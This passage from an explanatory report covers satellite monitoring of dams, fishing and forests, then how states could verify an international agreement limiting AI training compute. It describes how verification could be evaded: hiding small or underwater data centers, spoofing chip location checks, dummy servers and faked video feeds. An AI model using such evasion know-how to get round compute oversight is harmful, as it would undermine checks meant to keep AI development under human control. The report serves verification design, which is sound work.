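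Satellites can give a weaker party some of the information that a stronger one withholds. In December 2020 the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and Eyes on Earth launched the Mekong Dam Monitor, which publishes estimates of reservoir levels based on satellite images. Reservoirs are hard to hide, and radar can measure their surface through monsoon cloud. Within weeks of the launch, the river below China's Jinghong dam dropped sharply, and China told its neighbors several days later that it had cut the flow for work on the power grid. Outside observers could now see that the notice had come late, but they couldn't make China release the water. There is little evidence that the monitoring changed how China runs the dams.

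### Who supplies the evidence

The weaker parties in these cases rarely owned the sensors. The Peruvian monitors used alerts based on American Landsat images, and a foreign non-profit designed and ran their program. An international research team found the squid fleet, and an American institute watches the Mekong reservoirs.

Canada's Dark Vessel Detection program, which began in 2021, compares satellite images with AIS ship-tracking signals and reports untracked vessels to partner governments. The first partners were Ecuador, which used it around the Galápagos Islands, and small Pacific island states. In 2023 Canada agreed to give access to the Philippines, whose waters are full of militia boats that seldom appear on AIS. The program spares poor states the cost of buying radar images and hiring specialists, but it doesn't supply the ships they need to respond.

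A weaker party that relies on an outside provider for evidence doesn't control what is observed, and the provider may withdraw its data. The stronger party can also dismiss the findings as foreign propaganda, as China did over the Mekong. Governments can reduce this problem by publishing the method and using free images, such as those from Sentinel-1, so that a skeptical neighbor can repeat the analysis.

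Aid for equipment is also easier to obtain than aid for salaries, although Peru's experience suggests that paying people to act on the data may matter at least as much. CSIS urges the Philippines' partners to help the country build its own monitoring capacity before its 2028 elections, warning that a new government could abandon anything not established by then.

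## When does monitoring strengthen those who already hold power?

The villagers of Loreto and the small Pacific states gained from sensors they did not own. Such gains may be fragile or unusual for four reasons. A few states and companies control the images and can withhold them. Poor people are often easier to watch and punish than rich people. Published data help poachers as well as patrols. Finally, the people who design a monitoring system influence what counts as an offense.

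### Who can cut off the images

On 6 March 2025 the US government cut off Ukrainian forces' access to images it had bought from the American satellite company Maxar and shared through a government portal. Seyler (2025) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency attributed the suspension to the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. Maxar said it was serving its other customers as before, according to AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports that access was returning by 12 March, a day after talks between the two countries led to the lifting of restrictions on military aid.

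The cutoff lasted less than a week, but it began during a political quarrel and ended when the quarrel eased, so Washington was probably using the images as leverage. Small states that receive free ship detections from Canada run a similar risk if they fall out with the Canadian government.

A much wider cutoff followed in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 6 March, Planet, whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict zone indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026).

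The US government could have ordered satellite-imaging companies to withhold pictures instead of asking them to. US companies need a federal license, which allows such orders on national security grounds. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used this power, and that rules from 2020 limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A voluntary request avoids those limits. Companies also have reason to agree, because the US government is their largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes.

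Officials feared that Iran would use the images to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, and several outlets reported that Iran was getting images from China. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. Iran therefore probably lost little, while journalists and aid groups lost a way to check official claims. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem.

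The loss also affected ship tracking. Bellingcat, an investigative group, had used Planet's images to follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and often hid or falsified their AIS positions. Planet was restoring its Middle East images by 5 July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but in late November Militarnyi still described access as only partly restored.

Reporters found ways around the blackout. The *Washington Post* checked satellite images released by Iran against older Planet images and free European ones, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at US military sites. Withholding images can also help the weaker side. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because it feared Russia would exploit them.

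Users can protect themselves by using several suppliers, as long as different governments control those suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a one in ten chance of cutting off a user during a crisis. If three suppliers decide independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If all three follow requests from the same government, the chance stays close to one in ten. A rich state can also launch its own satellites, while a village or a small newsroom has to rely on existing suppliers.

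Public satellites provide a free second source of images. In 2026 reporters used images from the European Union's Copernicus program, which includes the Sentinel satellites, to find a suspected oil spill and tankers that were probably loading near Iran's Kharg Island. But these satellites also depend on governments. EU rules allow Copernicus to restrict data for security reasons. CJR reports that the Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next mission of Landsat, the American public program, and told NASA to study whether companies could take it over. The alerts that guided the monitors in Loreto were based on Landsat images.

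### The end of free forest images

Users can also lose access to images when a donor's money runs out. In September 2020 Norway signed a $43 million agreement with the satellite-services company KSAT and its partners Airbus and Planet, according to Eco-Business' *How better access to satellite imagery is helping fight deforestation*. The agreement gave everyone free, sharp pictures of the world's tropical forests. Norway's climate and forest initiative, NICFI, later warned in a statement published by KSAT that it couldn't keep paying for them alone, and that comparable public images might not arrive until 2032, when Europe plans to have sharper satellites operating.

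The program ended on 23 January 2025. On 1 April the mapping platform Global Forest Watch removed both the new and historical images, according to its *Planet Imagery is No Longer Available on GFW* (2025). Norway had planned a new phase for that year but canceled the tender after a losing bidder successfully challenged the contract in court, according to NICFI's *Norway cancels procurement for Tropical Forest Satellite Data Program*.

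Planet now sells the same monthly pictures for $1,800 a year, according to its *What is Tropical Forest Observatory?* One subscription covers downloads of about 15,000 square kilometers a month, enough for the land of about 230 communities the size of those in the Loreto trial. But it is for a single user, and Planet may suspend anyone who shares the account or the downloaded images. If each of the 39 communities in the program needed its own subscription, the total would be about $70,000 a year.

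Planet describes $1,800 as a much reduced price for researchers, non-profits and Indigenous organizations, and it also offers monthly plans. The price is modest for a university, but government use doesn't qualify, and Planet refers ministries to its sales staff. A poor country's forest agency could pay more for pictures of its own forests than a foreign researcher does.

Losing the sharper images probably damaged monitoring less than one might expect. Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, with 30- and 10-meter pixels, remained free on Global Forest Watch and can still reveal most clearings. Users had relied on the sharper images to identify what caused a clearing and to check whether alerts were correct, so the loss hurt attribution more than detection. Norway also kept funding forest monitoring in other ways, including $9.5 million for a data platform run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization,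 FAO (2025) reports.

Suppliers can cut off access to images more easily than to software. According to Google, one of its founders, Global Fishing Watch publishes datasets and code, and Skylight's detection models are open source. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, no supplier can take it back, but the model is useless without fresh images. If Planet stopped supplying Global Fishing Watch, analysts could still detect large ships with Sentinel radar, but they would lose their best view of small boats.

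### Whom it is easiest to watch

On its own, satellite monitoring can expose large operators more than small, poor ones. Radar detects a 50-meter trawler far more reliably than a canoe, and DETER's original limit spared most smallholders in Pará. Laws can reverse this, because a state can order its own licensed boats to carry trackers more easily than it can find foreign boats that never applied for a license. In 2023 the European Union extended compulsory tracking to fishing boats under 12 meters, although member states may exempt some boats under nine meters until the end of 2029. A tracker costs about the same on any boat, so it takes a larger share of a small boat's income.

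Whether a tracker harms a boat's owner depends partly on who can use the data. A fisher with a record of past trips can show that a wind farm or a new reserve would close off grounds the boat depends on. But if the records go only to the government, fishers can't use them to prove that a trawler entered waters reserved for small boats. Publishing trawler tracks while keeping those of small boats private would favor the weaker party, but the government would have to expose trawler owners, who have the best lawyers.

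Lawyers matter again once the authorities have issued a fine. Let *F* be the fine, *k* the cost of contesting it, and *r* the chance that the fine survives the challenge. An owner who cares only about money contests when

*k* + *r* × *F* < *F*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose challenging a fine costs 10,000 regardless of the fine's size. A smallholder faces a fine of 5,000, and a ranch that cleared a hundred times as much land faces one of 500,000.

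| | Smallholder, fined 5,000 | Ranch, fined 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence (*r* = 0.3) | Pays 5,000, or 100% | Contests, expects to lose 160,000, or 32% |
| Strong evidence (*r* = 0.9) | Pays 5,000, or 100% | Contests, expects to lose 460,000, or 92% |

When evidence is weak, the smallholder pays about three times as much per hectare as the ranch, even though the law treats them alike. If better sensing only led to more fines, that ratio would stay the same. If dated images also made the fines harder to overturn, the gap would nearly disappear. Legal aid would also close the gap, because a smallholder who could contest for free would expect to lose only 1,500 when the evidence is weak. But it would weaken deterrence, so a government that wants both fairness and less clearing has more reason to improve its evidence than to fund legal aid.

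Richer landowners in Brazil had better advice about how to avoid detection, but enforcement concentrated on large clearings, so the state did not simply punish the poor and spare the rich. That could change if finer sensors led officials to pursue smallholders because they are easier to punish than ranchers.

People who defend land against a company or a state are also easy to watch. In 2017 *The Intercept* published internal documents from TigerSwan, a security firm that worked for the company building an oil pipeline near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in the United States. The documents described aerial surveillance of the pipeline's opponents and efforts to infiltrate their camps. These methods used little AI, but software that sorts video and social media posts would make them cheaper.

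Community monitoring can add to this danger. A patrol app may record where and when monitors walk, and in Buen Jardín de Callarú the monitors also wrote down the names of suspects. If a corrupt official passed on these records, coca growers could find out who had collected the evidence against them. Satellite alerts reduce the risk when they let villagers document a clearing from a distance or let a national organization file the complaint in its own name. There is little public evidence on how often monitoring has exposed or protected defenders.

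### When published data help the poacher

Fishing crews can use public maps to find fish. Tuna fleets already hang satellite-linked echo sounders from drifting rafts to locate fish, and they can combine the readings with public maps of water temperature and chlorophyll. AIS can also reveal a good fishing ground or the position of a patrol ship, so fishers and patrols both have a reason to hide their positions.

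Data from tagged animals pose a sharper problem because they can lead a hunter to one particular animal. *Troubling Issues at the Frontier of Animal Tracking* (2017), by the biologist Steven Cooke and colleagues, describes several cases, including an attempt in India to break into an email account that received a collared tiger's positions, and requests from Minnesota anglers for researchers' data on the movements of tagged fish. The attempt in India failed, but it targeted private data, so secrecy isn't a complete protection either. These few cases show that the risk exists but not how common it is.

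Publishing data late protects moving animals much better than fixed sites. If an animal can move at up to two kilometers an hour, a hunter with a position one hour old has to search at most about 13 square kilometers. After three days, the search area could be as large as 65,000 square kilometers. A delay does not protect a nesting beach or a spawning ground, because animals return there every year, so researchers have to blur or withhold those locations.

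Delaying data does little harm to watchers who are building a case from past tracks, but it makes the data useless for directing a patrol. The usual solution is to give trusted users live data and everyone else a delayed or reduced version. Skylight does something similar by leaving part of its full platform off its public map. Someone must then decide whom to trust, and governments will qualify more easily than a fishing village that suspects its own ministry. Restricting data to protect animals from poachers can therefore leave weaker watchers with poorer data.

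Open data still seem more likely to narrow the information gap than to widen it. Industrial fleets could already pay for good forecasts, while detailed fishing data, as Google notes, were once too expensive for the countries that needed them most. A poor coastal state therefore learns more from a free map than a tuna company does.

### Who decides what counts as an offense

Toonen and Bush (2020), in *The digital frontiers of fisheries governance*, object that governments and companies often treat monitoring technology as a neutral route to transparency. Once an activity far from shore becomes visible, somebody can govern it, and the technology can influence who takes part in governing and who is left out. The New Inquiry's *The Enemy of All Mankind* makes a more hostile version of this argument, describing Global Fishing Watch as a tool that extends state authority across the high seas by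 locating offenders and leaving their fate to states.

A map of suspicious behavior can leave out the harm that licensed trawlers do. A government may sell fishing rights to a foreign fleet that takes most of the fish that coastal villagers depend on. If the trawlers keep their transponders on and stay within their zone, they will look law-abiding, while a villager who follows the remaining fish into a closed area will be breaking the law.

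Being absent from the data can also hurt people. If small boats appear on no map, an official choosing a site for a reserve or a port may treat their fishing grounds as empty water. The lack of data protects small-scale fishers from inspectors but also weakens their claim to the sea.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, is the classic account of this trade-off. Scott argued that modern states tried to make people and land "legible", or simple enough for officials to read from a distance. They imposed standard measures, permanent surnames and maps that gave each plot a single owner, which made it easier to tax people and draft them into armies. The simplifications then changed the things they described. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries counted mainly the timber a forest could yield, and replanted mixed woods as rows of a single species.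 Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters had left out of their tables, and later generations of trees grew poorly.

Forest alerts simplify land in a similar way. A satellite may record a family's rotating plots and a new cattle ranch as the same kind of loss, and an official who sees only the alert could treat both as crimes. Permits, land claims and local knowledge would distinguish the two, but someone has to collect that information and the official has to accept it.

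Scott didn't think legibility was always harmful. States need it to vaccinate people and deliver aid as well as to tax them. In his account, the worst disasters also required planners overconfident in their own designs, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. The same satellite program could therefore be fairly harmless in a country where people can sue the forest agency and dangerous in one where they can't. Legibility can also protect the weak, since a community whose boundaries appear on an official map can more easily prove that a logger crossed them.

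The rules at sea don't all come from the powerful either. The New Inquiry stresses that a group of American professors drafted laws for the oceans between 1929 and 1932. But the 200-nautical-mile zone, where unlicensed foreign fishing is an offense, owes much to Latin American and African governments that wanted to keep distant-water fleets away from their coasts. When Tuvalu arrests a longliner in its waters, it enforces a rule that poorer coastal states fought for.

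Open methods let outsiders challenge a definition. Raynor's and Seguin's teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions about protected areas, and readers could see from the published methods that the two were counting different places. Readers could not have made that comparison with a ministry's private map. Global Fishing Watch's *Global Ocean Mapping* defines transparency as making information available to everyone it affects, but a small-scale fisher who has no computer or doesn't share a language with the analysts gets little from a published dataset.

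In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which go further than openness. Under these principles, a community would decide what data others may collect about its people and land and how they may use it. This can conflict with publishing everything, because an open map may reveal a burial site or lead illegal miners to an isolated village.

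A community can apply such rules to the photographs, names and patrol routes that its own monitors gather. The Loreto program partly followed this approach by letting each community decide how to respond to a clearing. But the alerts came from a government platform, so officials could see the same clearings whatever the community chose. A village cannot stop satellites from passing overhead, and its control over the images depends on their owners' promises.

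## How well could outsiders detect a breach of an AI agreement?

Several groups have drafted international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of the drafts rely on controlling hardware. Developers build these systems through training, which keeps thousands of specialized chips running in a data center for weeks or months. A state checking a rival's compliance would need to know where the rival's chips are, what they are used for, and whether it has hidden any.

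Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, turn these questions into three tasks for the watcher: stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, ensure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find hidden capacity, meaning AI chips held outside those sites. The eight proposals they reviewed focus on chips that are already monitored.

### How small a site could break the rules

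A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement would forbid or regulate an activity. Drafters usually count the total arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set limit. That limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two.

How large a site a watcher must find depends on that choice. Size is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, rates the H100 at a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. These are the times a site would need to cross each limit, on the rough assumption that training runs at a third of that speed.

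| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 5 years | 480 years |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 6 months | 48 years |
| 10,000 | 42 hours | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 42 hours | 6 months |

If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁷ operations, a watcher could ignore sites of 1,000 chips, but under a limit of 10²⁴, such a site could break the agreement in under three weeks. The strictest draft would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

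### What satellites show of a data center

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that the cooling equipment is hard to hide. In sharp images, cooling units appear as rectangles with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Together, these features distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.

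Analysts estimate the power of the computers from the size and number of the cooling units:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches a permit document. It expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

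Images don't show the chips. Epoch AI usually infers their type from the date a site opened and the chips its owner is thought to have bought, but a state hiding a site would try to conceal those purchases too. The type matters because some chips do much less computing per watt. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing but only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center. A watcher who assumed that the campus used Nvidia's more efficient chips would have overestimated its computing capacity.

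An image doesn't show the workload either. The same building could be used to train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site.

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same percentage to a later total of 20.2 million chips. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database prioritizes large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so the remaining sites aren't necessarily hidden. But analysts found most of the listed sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, so the 46 percent is weak evidence that they could find a site nobody had mentioned.

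### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026, compares companies' statements about two sites with satellite images. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and an image from the previous day confirmed it. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

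The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Checking an arms-control limit would work in much the same way, by comparing the agreed number with a count from above. However, opponents could commission the flight because the site was in the United States. A rival state could close its airspace, which would leave the watcher with only satellites.

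The Ajman and Memphis analysts already knew where to look. The study concludes that images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown data center, because many data centers look generic. Images also show little change once a site is running, and a recent, sharp image can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI's later results weaken the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The objection about chip type still holds, and it also makes estimates of chip numbers less reliable.

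Thermal images, which record heat, could help show whether a site is running. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart, and the federation suggests testing such images on data centers. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a site has started up. Under an agreement, thermal images might help confirm that a site declared idle is cold. They wouldn't distinguish permitted from forbidden work, since both produce heat.

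### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that they rely on a single study, an experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built software in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to set a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

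Cooling needs also suggest a limit in this range. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so an array of towers would look out of place beside a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

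The conversion from megawatts to chips is approximate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts in total, which implies about 7,000 chips at 10 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work per watt. If a future chip did three times as much per watt as an H100, a 10-megawatt site could do the work of 20,000 to 30,000 H100s and be no easier for the satellites to find.

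Smaller sites also have more lookalikes. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Above the lower threshold, the United States alone has millions of ordinary businesses with similar equipment and power use. Software that searched a million buildings for ten hidden sites and wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false leads and at most ten real ones. Electricity records could narrow the list, but the watcher would need the utility's cooperation, and some sites generate their own power.

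### Why hidden capacity is the first check to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to become unworkable first as thresholds drop. A lower threshold means more sites to monitor and a higher cost, but it doesn't make a known chip harder to monitor. Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they use less power, employ fewer people and look more like their neighbors. Thresholds would probably have to drop, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Improved hardware and training spread across several locations would also make any given threshold harder to enforce.

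Records of chip sales limit how many chips a state could have hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, and that about a million chips may be unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips, though many of the chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively concealed it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

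If an agreement controlled all new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing, and searching for it would matter mainly when the agreement began. But old chips would remain useful for years. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators had to replace about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a secret store of 10,000 chips would lose only about 220 in five years.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a training site with 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it. The main obstacle to such a site is maintenance. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common repairs require someone to unplug or clean parts by hand. Construction would also be conspicuous, because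 only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Watchers could follow these ships with AIS and radar, much as they follow fishing fleets, although crews can falsify AIS signals. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites or disguised buildings on land are more likely hiding places.

### Following chips from the factory

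Chips made after an agreement begins would be easier to control, because very few companies can produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. Secret factories might become possible if thresholds fell far enough, but they would still be larger than the data centers that watchers would already be struggling to find.

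AI chips are harder to track after they are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Inspectors can check invoices and shipping records for a random sample, but sellers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. An agreement would therefore need some way to check where chips are after delivery.

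### Asking a chip where it is

Advanced AI chips can prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key, a process called attestation. It doesn't reveal their location, as *5G CATS* (2026) notes of Nvidia's system. To check that as well, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

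distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server contacts it, the signal has traveled at most about 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the nearest forbidden country is 2,000 kilometers from the server, the chip can't be there.

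*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a quick reply shows that a chip is near, but a slow one proves little, because an operator can delay a reply but can't send it faster than physics allows. Trusted servers therefore have to be close to the chips. Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say that this method typically shows only which country a chip is in, though a server very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely.

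A ship's crew can make AIS broadcast any position, whereas falsifying a chip's location requires defeating the timing check or the identity check. Someone might do this by stealing the chip's key, relaying messages through another machine, or taking control of a trusted server. Stronger physical protection for the key and a registry of where each chip belongs would make this harder.

Like AIS, the method works only if the device cooperates. A chip in a warehouse or at a disconnected secret site sends no reply. A registry would at least let the watcher see which registered chips had stopped replying, but it would not list chips that nobody had registered.

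Avellar and Grunewald estimate that chip tracking would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own. Nvidia's trade group still calls mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a US congressman sponsoring a bill to require it, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing.

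That bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The US Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including location checks and inspections. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the act as part of the annual defense bill.

### Inspections and dummy servers

Inspectors inside a data center can count chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering, but they can be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a facility with non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald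 recommend checking the identity of company staff beforehand and testing that the equipment works. Inspectors can also verify a powered-on chip's identity using its key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

Warning gives a cheater time to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, a word that doesn't guarantee surprise. Random return requests are an alternative, in which inspectors pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. If a share *m* of the registered chips has gone elsewhere, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is

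1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 5 percent of an owner's chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 60 chosen at random would detect the shortage about 95 percent of the time. The odds are nearly the same whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. These figures assume that the owner can't retrieve a missing chip before the deadline or pass off a fake.

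Video inspections cost less, but software can now generate a convincing false feed in real time. An inspector can counter this by asking staff to do unpredictable things, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

None of this helps if inspectors visit only the sites a state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on visits to declared sites in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It then began judging each country on a wider range of information. AI inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice and enough evidence to choose which ones.

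### Checking what the chips compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research organization RAND, analyzes how states could check the use of thousands of chips over several months without exposing one another's secrets. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
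|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides check the data passing between chips | Strong versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and repeated work | Meters measure activity, and trusted computers rerun parts of declared training | Unsolved technical problems |
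| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Staff may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, networks and signals | Hard for other countries to verify |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer of verification, if fully developed, could be enough to check compliance, and that several together would make up for one another's errors. Satellite images are only a supplement in their scheme.

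Rerunning part of a declared training job shows whether the declaration is true, but it doesn't reveal other work at the site. Inspectors could estimate the site's total computing from its electricity use or other physical activity and compare that with the declared total. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A run just over the strictest draft limit, 10²⁴ operations, would use about 6 percent of that, so the estimate's error would have to be smaller than 6 percent to reveal it. At a site with 100,000 chips, the error would have to be smaller than about 0.6 percent. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to check this way because a forbidden run would take up most of a large site's capacity for months.

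Inspectors could avoid some of the difficulty of detecting a breach by shutting down chips whose work they can't check. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes monitored sites controllable when other methods fail. A shutdown would also stop the permitted work on those chips, so states have reason to pay for better checks.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak trade secrets and military information and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the monitoring equipment. States would probably be reluctant to join a system that lets one state switch off another's chips.

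### The people who work there

Staff may be the best source of information about a data center that satellites can't identify. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) point out that data centers depend on researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers. They consider whistleblowers especially valuable for international checks, because foreign inspectors couldn't get the information any other way.

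The chance that someone reports a secret site depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent. With ten it is about 18 percent, so this check also weakens as sites get smaller. In an authoritarian state the individual chance may be far lower, and one frightening punishment could lower it for everybody. The same fear would make interviews less useful, so whistleblowing and interviews wouldn't fail independently.

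### How soon the tools could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates locating chips by the timing of their replies as highly feasible within two to four years, though imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think it could begin in about a year. The two estimates overlap, since the first means 2027–2029 and the second late 2027.

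In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ben Harack and colleagues judged that verifying international AI agreements is feasible within a few years. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until engineers solve a list of open problems. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined state.

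These judgments mostly assume that the watcher knows where the chips are or has many people to ask. Koopmanschap and Barten call for research into whether new or combined methods could find small hidden sites, or whether some sites are too small for any method to detect.

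## Which lessons from fishing and forests apply to AI agreements?

No state has yet had to enforce an international limit on training AI, so anyone drafting one has to reason from other kinds of monitoring. Nuclear arms control is the usual model. Fishing and forestry add evidence on how thousands of watched parties behave once satellites can detect what they do. Five lessons seem to apply to AI, though none fits perfectly.

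### Check reports with a sensor the reporter does not control

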